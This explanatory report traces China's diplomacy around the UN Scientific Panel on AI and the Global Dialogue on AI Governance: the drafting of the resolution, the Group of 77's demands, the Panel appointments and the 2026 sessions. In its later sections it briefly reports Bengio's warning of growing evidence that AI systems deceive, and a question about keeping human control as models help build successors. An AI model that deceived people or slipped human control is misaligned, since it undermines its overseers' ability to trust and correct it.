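# China's support for the UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

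## The two UN bodies and China's earlier stance on AI at the UN

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) on 26 August 2025. The Panel's 40 experts assess existing research on AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make rules that bind states or companies.

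China backed both bodies. During the negotiations, the public learned its position mainly through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates at the UN through a single spokesperson. This makes it harder to tell what China itself wanted, but its own statements from 2023 and 2024, before the talks began, help clarify this.

### What the resolution created

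The UN General Assembly established both bodies in 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. In UN usage, "modalities" are the rules for who picks a body's members, whom it reports to, where it meets and what it may produce.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Negotiators made this limit explicit in the third revised draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Autonomous weapons and other military uses are therefore left to other forums.

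The Panel's members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. They synthesize and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They write one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could tell governments how well a safety technique works, for example, but not that they should require it. The Panel presents the report at the Dialogue. Its two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear what governments think.

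The UN Secretary-General and governments share control over who sits on the Panel. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria, then recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which makes the appointments. States may nominate candidates, and he must give those nominations "due consideration" but does not have to accept them. He must weigh expertise, the mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so China and the United States, where much of the world's AI research takes place, can have at most two seats each.

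The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and always alongside some other UN event. The resolution provided for an informal launch meeting in New York in September 2025. It then placed the 2026 session in Geneva, next to the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency), and the 2027 session in New York, next to a UN forum on science and technology for development. Each session has a plenary open to all participants, a segment for senior government representatives and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven topics:

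- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the compatibility of different approaches to AI governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

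The list sets the range of possible topics, and two Co-Chairs choose the main ones for each session. They also usually write a summary of the session in their own name, which governments do not negotiate line by line. For the 2027 session, however, the Co-Chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is as close as the resolution comes to a negotiated outcome.

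The two bodies have fairly limited resources. The Secretary-General has to staff them "within existing resources", and the resolution calls for voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, for instance to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. The future of both bodies is also uncertain, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

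### From the Global Digital Compact to adoption

Eleven months before the resolution, UN members had already decided to set up the two bodies. The decision is in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future of 22 September 2024. The 2025 talks were therefore about how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, not whether they would exist.

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to run those talks, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The two co-facilitators consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other stakeholders on 18 February, then gathered the main points in the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025). After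 a first draft and four revisions, the General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which requires only that no state object. There was no vote, so China has none on record. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports speeches by Iraq, for the Group of 77 and China, and by Denmark, for the European Union. The EU had cared most about the Panel's scientific independence and about opening the Dialogue to more than governments.

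### How the Group of 77 and China works

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It now has 134 members, according to its own description. The chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and the country that holds it speaks for the whole Group. Iraq held the chair in 2025 and read out the Group's statements on the Panel and the Dialogue. Kenya handled the day-to-day bargaining, and at the adoption the Group of 77 (2025) thanked the Kenyan delegation for representing it through eight months of negotiation.

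The Group's double name reflects the ambiguity of China's status. The Group lists China as a member, but China regards itself as an outside partner. *China, always a member of the Global South* (2023), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, says that China, "though not a member", has always worked with the Group. In practice, China aligns itself with the Group's positions but can also speak for itself.

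Every decision in the Group requires consensus, which formally gives each country the same power to object. *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), a Global Observatory article by Max-Otto Baumann and Anna Novoselova, describes less equal participation in practice. Baumann and Novoselova, researchers at the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, interviewed UN delegates. Only 10 to 30 states are said to take an active part. Delegates have to be in the room to have any influence because there is no system for written comments, and many missions have only a handful of diplomats. China does not have that problem, and over the past decade it has gone from silent observer to something of a "big brother" in the Group. Smaller countries feel this pressure, but they stay because the Group supports some of their proposals in return, even if it may block others.

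A Group statement is a compromise among more than 130 states. It is evidence of what China accepted, because China could have blocked any demand it strongly opposed or publicly distanced itself from it. But the statement does not prove what China most wanted. Kenya or Brazil, for example, may have proposed a given demand, and China may have gone along in return for support on something else. China may also have wanted things that the Group's position left out. Outsiders cannot trace who proposed what because the Group keeps no minutes of its meetings.

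The Group's outward unity doesn't help much here. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach, 2025) found that the Group's solidarity in the General Assembly has held even as its members' incomes have diverged. Yet *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China* (Li and Danish, 2024), written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, says that "differences of national interests abound". If both are right, members are making concessions to each other in private that don't appear in the common statement.

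The resolution reflects any single country's wishes even less directly than the Group's own position did, because the Group then had to negotiate with everyone else. Iraq told the General Assembly that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility". In February, the Group of 77 (2025) was still asking for the Panel's plenary to consist of government representatives, but the resolution settled on 40 experts serving in their personal capacity.

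### What China had said in its own name

China's own texts are better evidence of its preferences. The most complete is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme.

Much of the Initiative is about who gets to develop AI. It says all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology, whatever their size or social system, and asks suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The passage names no country but almost certainly refers to the United States, which had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Initiative also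 favours testing systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control, and taking a gradual approach with decisions made by consensus.

The UN appears at the very end of the Initiative, which calls for a greater voice for developing countries and then supports discussions within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI". This is early support for the UN as the venue, nearly a year before the Global Digital Compact, but it extends only to discussions and gives no detail on what the institution would do or who would run it. Taken literally, an institution that governs AI would be more ambitious than a panel that reviews research and a forum for discussion. However, the Initiative does not propose a scientific panel, so it gives little evidence of how much China wanted one. It also calls on major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with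 military AI, which the 2025 resolution does not cover.

China quickly brought the Initiative to the UN. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, its UN ambassador, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text of the Initiative as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including sustainable development, international security and the treaty banning biological weapons.

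China then put forward its own resolution, 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The draft, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), initially had 28 sponsors including China, none of them Western. By the time of adoption it had more than 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, as the Associated Press reporter Lederer (2024) noted in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*.

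The resolution encourages richer states to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard phrase meaning that transfers are voluntary. It also asks the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu Cong, by then China's ambassador, told reporters that US restrictions did not foster such an environment. He was objecting to a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to limit American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

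Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. The adopted text is narrower. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation and recognizes that the UN system has an important role in AI capacity-building. On AI governance itself, it calls only for developing countries to have a meaningful part in international forums, without making the UN the main one. Fu's press remarks are probably a better guide to China's preferences, because the text reflects what 193 states were willing to adopt.

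The United States had proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of 21 March 2024. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, though Bloomberg (2024) reported that it joined only at the last minute. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the US ambassador had been trying to persuade China since December. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building, which seems fair. The US-led text covers AI governance broadly. It calls on countries to safeguard human rights, protect personal data and monitor AI for risks, and it states explicitly that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to AI. China's text focuses on the gap between rich and poor countries and what rich countries should do about it.

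The difference between the Chinese and American resolutions is one of emphasis. China's also calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and refers repeatedly to human rights, while the American one addresses developing countries' concerns about jobs, electricity and broadband. Neither is binding and neither covers military AI, although Fu said that China was taking part in talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and would broadly support a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI.

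The 2025 resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue reuses part of resolution 78/311, which China had brought to the General Assembly a year earlier. Paragraph 9 of the 2025 resolution encourages UN agencies to do research and mapping on AI capacity-building, report on progress and "provide tailored assistance". Resolution 78/311 contains almost the same passage, with the tasks in the same order. The Group of 77 and China called capacity-building its first priority, but the match does not show that China put the passage there, because UN negotiators constantly reuse wording that states have already agreed to.

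## What China and the Group of 77 sought, and what the text gave them

During eight months of talks, China appears to have published nothing of its own on how the Panel should be appointed or how the Dialogue should run. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page links to written submissions from organizations but shows none from China. China did speak for itself on the UN's broader role when its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised at a side event on 6 May 2025 to "support the central role of the UN in promoting global AI governance" (Zhang, *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*, *China Daily*, 2025).

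China also spoke on 26 August, when the General Assembly adopted the resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, China's delegate supported the statement Iraq had just made for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed both bodies and hoped they would start work soon. The delegate did not mention how experts should be selected, who should take part in the Dialogue or what it should produce. On these points there is only the Group's position, which China backed but may not have shaped.

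### The Group's model: a climate panel for AI

The Group of 77 set out its demands in February and March 2025, before the co-facilitators had written a first draft. On 19 February, it asked for a Panel "akin to the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IPCC's members are governments, which meet in plenary to decide which reports they want and elect a bureau, a kind of steering committee, to oversee the work. Scientists in working groups write the reports, and governments then approve the summaries line by line.

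The Group asked for the same layers: a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states with a fair spread of regions, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. It did not say whether governments should also approve the summaries line by line, the step that gives them the most direct influence over the climate reports.

The Group of 77 justified this in its statement of 14 March by saying that the Panel needed "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It did not elaborate, but its reasoning was probably that the Panel cannot make anyone act on its findings, and a government that helped commission an assessment will find it harder to dismiss the result. Developing countries also worried that a panel chosen purely on scientific reputation could have few members from outside the handful of countries where much of the world's AI research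 takes place.

The co-facilitators had proposed an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee. The Group "strongly" rejected this, arguing that a committee was unnecessary if scientists were subject to published criteria and states elected the bureau.

The Group also wanted the Panel to do more than the final text provided for. It asked for annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports, and for the power to commission new studies where research was lacking, particularly on developing countries. Its non-exhaustive list of possible themes had five entries under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems". In March it added that both bodies should stay focused on sustainable development, and that the Panel should offer fellowships or training programmes.

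For the Dialogue, the Group wanted two separate tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for companies, academics and civil society groups to discuss technical and ethical questions. It rejected the co-facilitators' suggestion of "connected" tracks because it believed governments should lead on policy. It wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks or ways for countries to cooperate. If the Dialogue met only once a year, the Group wanted it to stay in one place, arguing that moving it would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The Group saw no need for a high-level review of either the Panel or the Dialogue.

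### The case for keeping governments at a distance

The European Union, which put the Panel's scientific independence and an open Dialogue first, wanted nearly the opposite.

The best argument for independence, like the Group's argument for legitimacy, starts from the fact that the Panel has no power except its credibility. Governments have a stake in the Panel's findings because they buy AI, promote their own AI companies and compete with each other over the technology. An expert who owes a seat to a government may hesitate to report something that embarrasses it, and readers in other countries may suspect such hesitation even when there is none.

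Seven civil society groups, including the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, made a version of this argument in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025). They were responding to the first draft, which had an elected committee alongside an expert one. They warned that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". They also argued that good experts have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that isn't truly independent.

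The signatories objected that separate tracks would keep the people who build AI, and the people it affects, apart from the people who write the rules. They thought the whole purpose of the Dialogue was to put those affected by AI in direct contact with those developing it. They also wanted the Panel and the Dialogue tied to international human rights law and to the UN's human rights office, and complained that the first draft ignored high-risk uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. Governments are often the ones using AI in these ways, which is a good reason not to let them alone decide what the Dialogue discusses.

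Both civil society and business opposed negotiated outcomes. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories thought such outcomes would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. The International Chamber of Commerce feared that participants would argue over wording instead of exchanging experience.

Companies and civil society had reason to worry about being shut out, because they had already been shut out of most of the talks. They were invited only twice, for a couple of hours each time, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025). The UN's timetable also lists two meetings with them and twelve with member states.

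The two camps were closer on the Panel than this suggests. The Group accepted that the scientists should be independent, and the joint letter acknowledged that the Panel would need political support. They disagreed about whether governments should oversee the scientists.

### Who picks the Panel

The drafts show how this disagreement played out. The rule for appointing the Panel changed in every one of them.

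The zero draft of 19 March split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's five regional groups. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would therefore have held 24 of the elected seats between them. But the Expert Committee would oversee everything the Panel published, while the Advisory Committee would only "contribute". Members of both would serve in their personal capacity, so even the elected committee would not have been a plenary of governments.

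The first revision (Rev1), of 15 May, replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose them. States would nominate and elect ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would name the other ten. The election would take place in a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

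This was the closest any draft came to the Group's plenary, but governments would have supervised the Panel from outside instead of being members of it. The draft also included the kind of selection committee that the Group had rejected in March.

Rev2, the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, included neither the plenary nor the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would run an open call and would have to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states and by others. He would then recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. States could presumably accept or reject the list but not swap individual names.

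Both camps objected to Rev2. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published by Global Partners Digital on 17 June, called it "a clear regression" with a more state-centric appointment process, and asked for stakeholders to regain a broader role in selection. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support the draft. According to the report, the Group wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws, and wanted member states to come first in AI governance. Global Partners Digital opposed the Group's position, but its account is consistent with what the Group had said in February and March.

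The Group's refusal probably cost the co-facilitators several weeks. When they sent out Rev2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) were planning to seek final agreement shortly after a meeting on 11 June. Instead they issued a third revision on 24 June, with several changes in the Group's direction:

- The Panel would update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, not once.
- No more than two Panel members could share a nationality.
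- Donors' contributions would be public. The Group had asked in March for transparency about funding.
- The Dialogue's topic of "capacity gaps", two words in Rev2, became a full passage on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills.
- A new paragraph called on UN agencies to help with capacity-building.

That last paragraph contains the passage that closely matches China's 2024 resolution. The passage is in neither the zero draft nor Rev2, so it seems to have been added just after the Group withheld its support. This timing makes it more likely that a member of the Group asked for it, though many members besides China had an interest in capacity-building.

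Rev4, the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, removed both the limit on nationality and the "due consideration" for states' nominations, so the Secretary-General would have had no formal duty to consider those nominations when he drew up the list. The draft kept the open call and the Assembly's power to appoint. It also limited members from the same institution to two and required the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

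### From the silence procedure to adoption

The co-facilitators meant Rev4 to be the final text. They put it under a "silence procedure" until 1 p.m. the next day, 18 July (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). Under this procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before the deadline.

Someone almost certainly objected, because the General Assembly adopted a different text. The UN's timetable stops at Rev4, but *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a later UN document list, includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. According to the UN General Assembly record, the President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August. The public documents do not show who broke the silence or what they asked for. They list no letter from the co-facilitators with the fifth revision, although one accompanied each of the previous four.

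In the final text, after Rev4, the limit of two members per nationality came back, alongside the limit per institution. "Due consideration" also returned, but only for nominations from member states, whereas Rev2 and Rev3 had also mentioned "other nominations". The United Kingdom, worried about the nationality limit, told the Assembly that the rule did not create "national entitlements or country slots".

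Meanwhile the Dialogue's outcome became weaker. Rev1 had provided for the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance whenever the Dialogue met in New York. Rev2 reduced this to a chapter in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. In Rev3, the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June, it became a separate resolution on AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this as contentious, and Rev4 replaced it with intergovernmental "negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The adopted text provides only for "consultations to agree on common understandings", and the United States objected even to that.

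Judging from the drafts, states may have gained more say over the Panel's membership in exchange for giving up a negotiated declaration. If so, the Group got the say over membership it wanted but not the declaration. But this is a guess, and different delegations may have pushed for each change separately.

A gain for the Group is not automatically a gain for China. The nationality limit, for example, leaves more seats for countries with few prominent AI researchers but restricts China, which has many.

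### Demands and results

The table compares what the Group asked for in February and March with what the UN General Assembly adopted in August.

| Issue | What the Group wanted | What the adopted text provides | Did the Group get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plenary | Governments form the Panel's plenary and elect its bureau | 40 experts in their personal capacity, who elect their own chairs; the Co-Chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year | No |
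| Selection | No selection committee; states nominate and elect the bureau; merit-based choice of independent scientists | No committee; the Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, with "due consideration" for states' nominations; the General Assembly appoints | Partly |
| Capacity-building | A central aim of both bodies, with fellowships or training through the Panel | A topic for the Dialogue; encouragement to UN agencies to help; no fellowships | Partly |
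| Rotation of venue | No change of location each year | Alternates between Geneva and New York | No |
| Separate tracks | One track for governments and another for everyone else | A shared plenary with a high-level segment for governments, plus thematic discussions | No |
| Negotiated outcome | Policy recommendations, shared frameworks or cooperation mechanisms | A Co-Chairs' summary each year; consultations on "common understandings" at the second Dialogue | Partly, in a weak form |
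| Review | No high-level review of either body | The General Assembly may decide in its 82nd session whether the terms of reference continue | No |

The Group lost on almost every proposal that would have put governments in charge. Its clearest success was on selecting panel members. States can nominate candidates and the General Assembly has the final vote, although the Secretary-General chooses the 40 names that go to the Assembly.

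The Group got many provisions on capacity-building but very little money for it. The resolution only encourages UN agencies to help "within their respective mandates and resources". At the adoption, the UN Secretariat put the costs it could already estimate at $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, and assumed that voluntary contributions would cover travel. That would not pay for much of a fellowship programme. The Panel also has to work from existing research, as the ICC had urged, so it can't commission the studies on developing countries that the Group wanted.

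The result on review is harder to judge. Early drafts stated that the two bodies "shall be reviewed" in 2027. The adopted wording makes the review optional, which is closer to what the Group wanted, but it also opens discussion of whether the bodies should continue. Because the Group wanted them to be permanent, this may be worse for it than a routine review.

### Joining the consensus

Iran, a member of the Group, told the General Assembly that the priorities in a letter from the Group had been "largely disregarded". It listed a plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome every two years, and fellowships. The criticism is fair except on nominations, where it is too harsh given what states recovered after Rev4.

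Iraq's statement for the whole Group of 77 was milder. The Group was "pleased to join consensus" on the resolution, which it called a "balanced and forward-looking foundation" for cooperation on AI governance. It no longer mentioned a plenary of governments, separate tracks or a fixed venue. But it said its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise" on its core priorities. It put capacity-building first, followed by meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

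## What China has said and done at the two bodies since adoption

On 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, China's Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the Dialogue's informal launch in New York. He called the resolution "a significant step forward in global AI governance" and thanked the Secretary-General and the co-facilitators for their work (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

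Most of the speech applied five principles to AI. They come from the Global Governance Initiative, a general plan for reforming international institutions that Xi had proposed shortly before, so Ma had to explain what each one meant for this technology:

- Sovereign equality means that every country has a right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it. In practice, this is a request for more seats for developing countries wherever governments discuss AI rules.
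- The international rule of law means following the UN Charter and resisting the "overstretching of the national security concept". This was probably another reference to US limits on chip exports, which Washington justifies on security grounds.
- Multilateralism means treating the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance and gradually building a framework and standards that most countries accept. This goes beyond the resolution, which gives neither body the power to set standards.
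- A people-centred approach means that all countries share in AI's benefits. European governments use similar words to talk about individual rights, but Ma did not mention human rights.
- Real actions means carrying out the Global Digital Compact and China's own 2024 resolution on capacity-building.

Ma mentioned the Panel only in his opening praise. He did not discuss who should sit on it, how to protect its independence or who should pay for it. He said he hoped the Dialogue would reinforce the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed two months earlier. The speech is good evidence that China wants the UN involved in AI governance, but weaker evidence that China cares how the two bodies work.

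### The vote on the Panel

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates for the Scientific Panel in October 2025 and announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. China, the United States and Germany each had two people on the list, the most the resolution allows, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Every other country on the list had one.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members on 12 February. The United States, which considers the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, but does not list the states in favour. China was almost certainly one of them, because it neither voted against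 nor abstained, and its delegate spoke at the meeting.

Uruguay, which now spoke for the Group of 77 and China, supported the Secretary-General's list, credited him with trying to represent all regions, and regretted that there had been a vote. Two members of the Group, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not follow this position.

In its own name, China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Panel cannot train anyone or buy computers, so the request can only apply to what the Panel studies. For example, it could assess which skills and infrastructure poorer countries lack and which kinds of help have worked.

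### The Chinese members and the Panel's independence

One of the two Chinese members, Song Haitao, heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University jointly support. He also directs the university's School of Artificial Intelligence. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) adds that he co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots and that his institute has helped start more than 20 companies. The other member, Wang Jian, is a cloud-computing specialist and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

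Neither the university's announcement nor the UN's account of the vote identifies who nominated Song and Wang. States could nominate candidates, and Ukraine's delegate referred to one member as Russia's nominee. The positions Song and Wang hold make government backing plausible.

All Panel members serve in their personal capacity, but Song and Wang have since appeared in public in roles close to the Chinese state. On 5 May 2026 both spoke at UN headquarters to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of states that China co-chairs with Zambia. They attended as "CAST consultants to the UN", not as Panel members. CAST, the China Association for Science and Technology, is a national scientific organization with a Communist Party leadership group. According to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026),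 they and a third Chinese scientist presented China's use of AI for the benefit of developing countries.

Similarly, at the Dialogue in July, the Panel's Chinese scientists systematically presented China's achievements in AI, its experience of governing the technology and its international contributions, according to China Electronics News' *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026). The newspaper drew on the industry ministry's social media account, so this may be closer to how the ministry wanted to present the scientists than to what they said. Still, a ministry that describes independent experts as promoting the country's record makes it harder for others to trust their independence.

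Other countries' links to Panel members also raise questions. Ukraine abstained in February because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. In June, Poland and the United Arab Emirates told the General Assembly they were proud of their nationals on the Panel, and Brazil said that its member embodied an approach Brazil had long advocated. The European Union asked how the Panel would handle conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes.

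In February, the United Kingdom urged Panel members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and settling disagreements. In June, it was still asking whether the Panel would publish its methodology.

The Panel's Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They described the Panel's safeguards at a General Assembly meeting on 19 June, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, and the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. No member can veto the majority's view. Members who disagree with the final text can have their disagreement stated at the end of the report, but none did for the first report.

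Song and Wang therefore let the first report go forward without a recorded objection, even though it contains strong warnings about risk. This counts against the idea that they are on the panel to keep such warnings out. They could still have influenced the report earlier, since Ressa said members had to "build toward the center" to reach agreement, and outsiders cannot see who asked for which changes.

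### What China asked for and what the Panel reported

China's delegate also spoke at the June meeting, aligning China with the Group of 77's statement and supporting the Panel's "independence, objectivity, and professionalism". The delegate then made three requests. The first was for a response to developing countries' concerns, with capacity-building as a core item and more open-source AI, because, the delegate said, the world did not want "an AI Iron curtain". The second was for practical, "actionable" recommendations and examples of good international cooperation. The third was for the Panel to remain neutral and open and to stay in contact with governments.

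China's request for recommendations conflicts with the Panel's mandate. Nearly an hour before China spoke, Bengio had explained that the Panel does not make recommendations because that would quickly politicize it. China's delegate was probably reading from a prepared text. The Group of 77 had also asked about recommendations, and Kenya and the Philippines asked about them even after Bengio's answer. India, though also a member of the Group, wanted the Panel to avoid "policy prescription".

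None of China's points concerned the dangers of AI. Russia asked how humans could keep control of AI as models start to help build their successors, and the EU asked for briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by non-state groups. China had only three minutes to speak, while groups such as the EU had five, so the omission doesn't prove that China is indifferent to risk. But China raised capacity-building in both of its statements to the Assembly about the Panel's work in 2026, so that is fairly clearly its priority.

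The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The report's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Policymakers also face a dilemma, because if they wait for firm evidence before regulating, they may miss the chance to prevent harm. In the accompanying press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deception by AI systems. He said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

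The Panel found that AI is spreading quickly, with more than a billion people using conversational AI every week, but that adoption lags in developing countries. Models cover only a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and translation errors in some languages could interfere with medical diagnosis and treatment. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 most powerful AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to ITHome's *联合国专家组警告：AI能力进步速度已超过科学认知* (2026).

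China speaks alongside developing countries about unequal access to AI, but it and the United States together hold 90% of this computing power. China has far less of it than the United States, but far more than almost any other member of the Group of 77.

The report partly met China's request on capacity. UN News (2026) explained that countries need investment in infrastructure, education, expertise and institutions to govern and use AI "on their own terms", but capacity-building is not one of the report's seven domains. In June, Bengio had listed it with management and reliability in one working group, but that domain's published name is "Management, governance & reliability".

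China's government does not appear to have published a response to the report's findings. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the findings, including the warnings. Its English article quoted Bengio on catastrophic harm, and its Chinese-language article, *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026), said that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks could have catastrophic consequences. The coverage suggests that the authorities were comfortable with the warnings being reported, but it does not commit China to any particular action.

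### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held their first consultations on 13 January 2026. There, the Group of 77 asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" that would shape the Dialogue's format, location and participation, with states' priorities at the centre of the outcomes. It also said that discussions of AI governance must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, particularly from developed to developing countries.

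This was softer than the Group's 2025 position. The Group no longer asked for separate tracks for governments and everyone else, which the resolution had already ruled out, but it still wanted governments to lead.

About 1,500 delegates were expected in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Yicai's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The meeting had four priority themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity-building and AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Capacity-building, the main concern of China and the Group, had its own theme, alongside two that European governments had pressed more strongly.

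Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, led the delegation and spoke at the opening. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel, offered to help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technology and services, and supported open-source innovation. Like Ma, he called for a governance framework and standards with broad consensus.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke the same day in the discussion on AI divides. He also called for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to "independently choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides", according to the summary in *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

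Jia defines digital sovereignty as a country's freedom to choose its suppliers, whereas the term more often means a state's control over the data, networks and technology within its borders. This definition was probably a response to US pressure on other governments to avoid Chinese technology. It has obvious appeal for countries that want cheap AI and do not want to choose between the US and China, and it suits Chinese companies that want to sell to them. Taken literally, though, it would also rule out China pressing countries to buy Chinese products.

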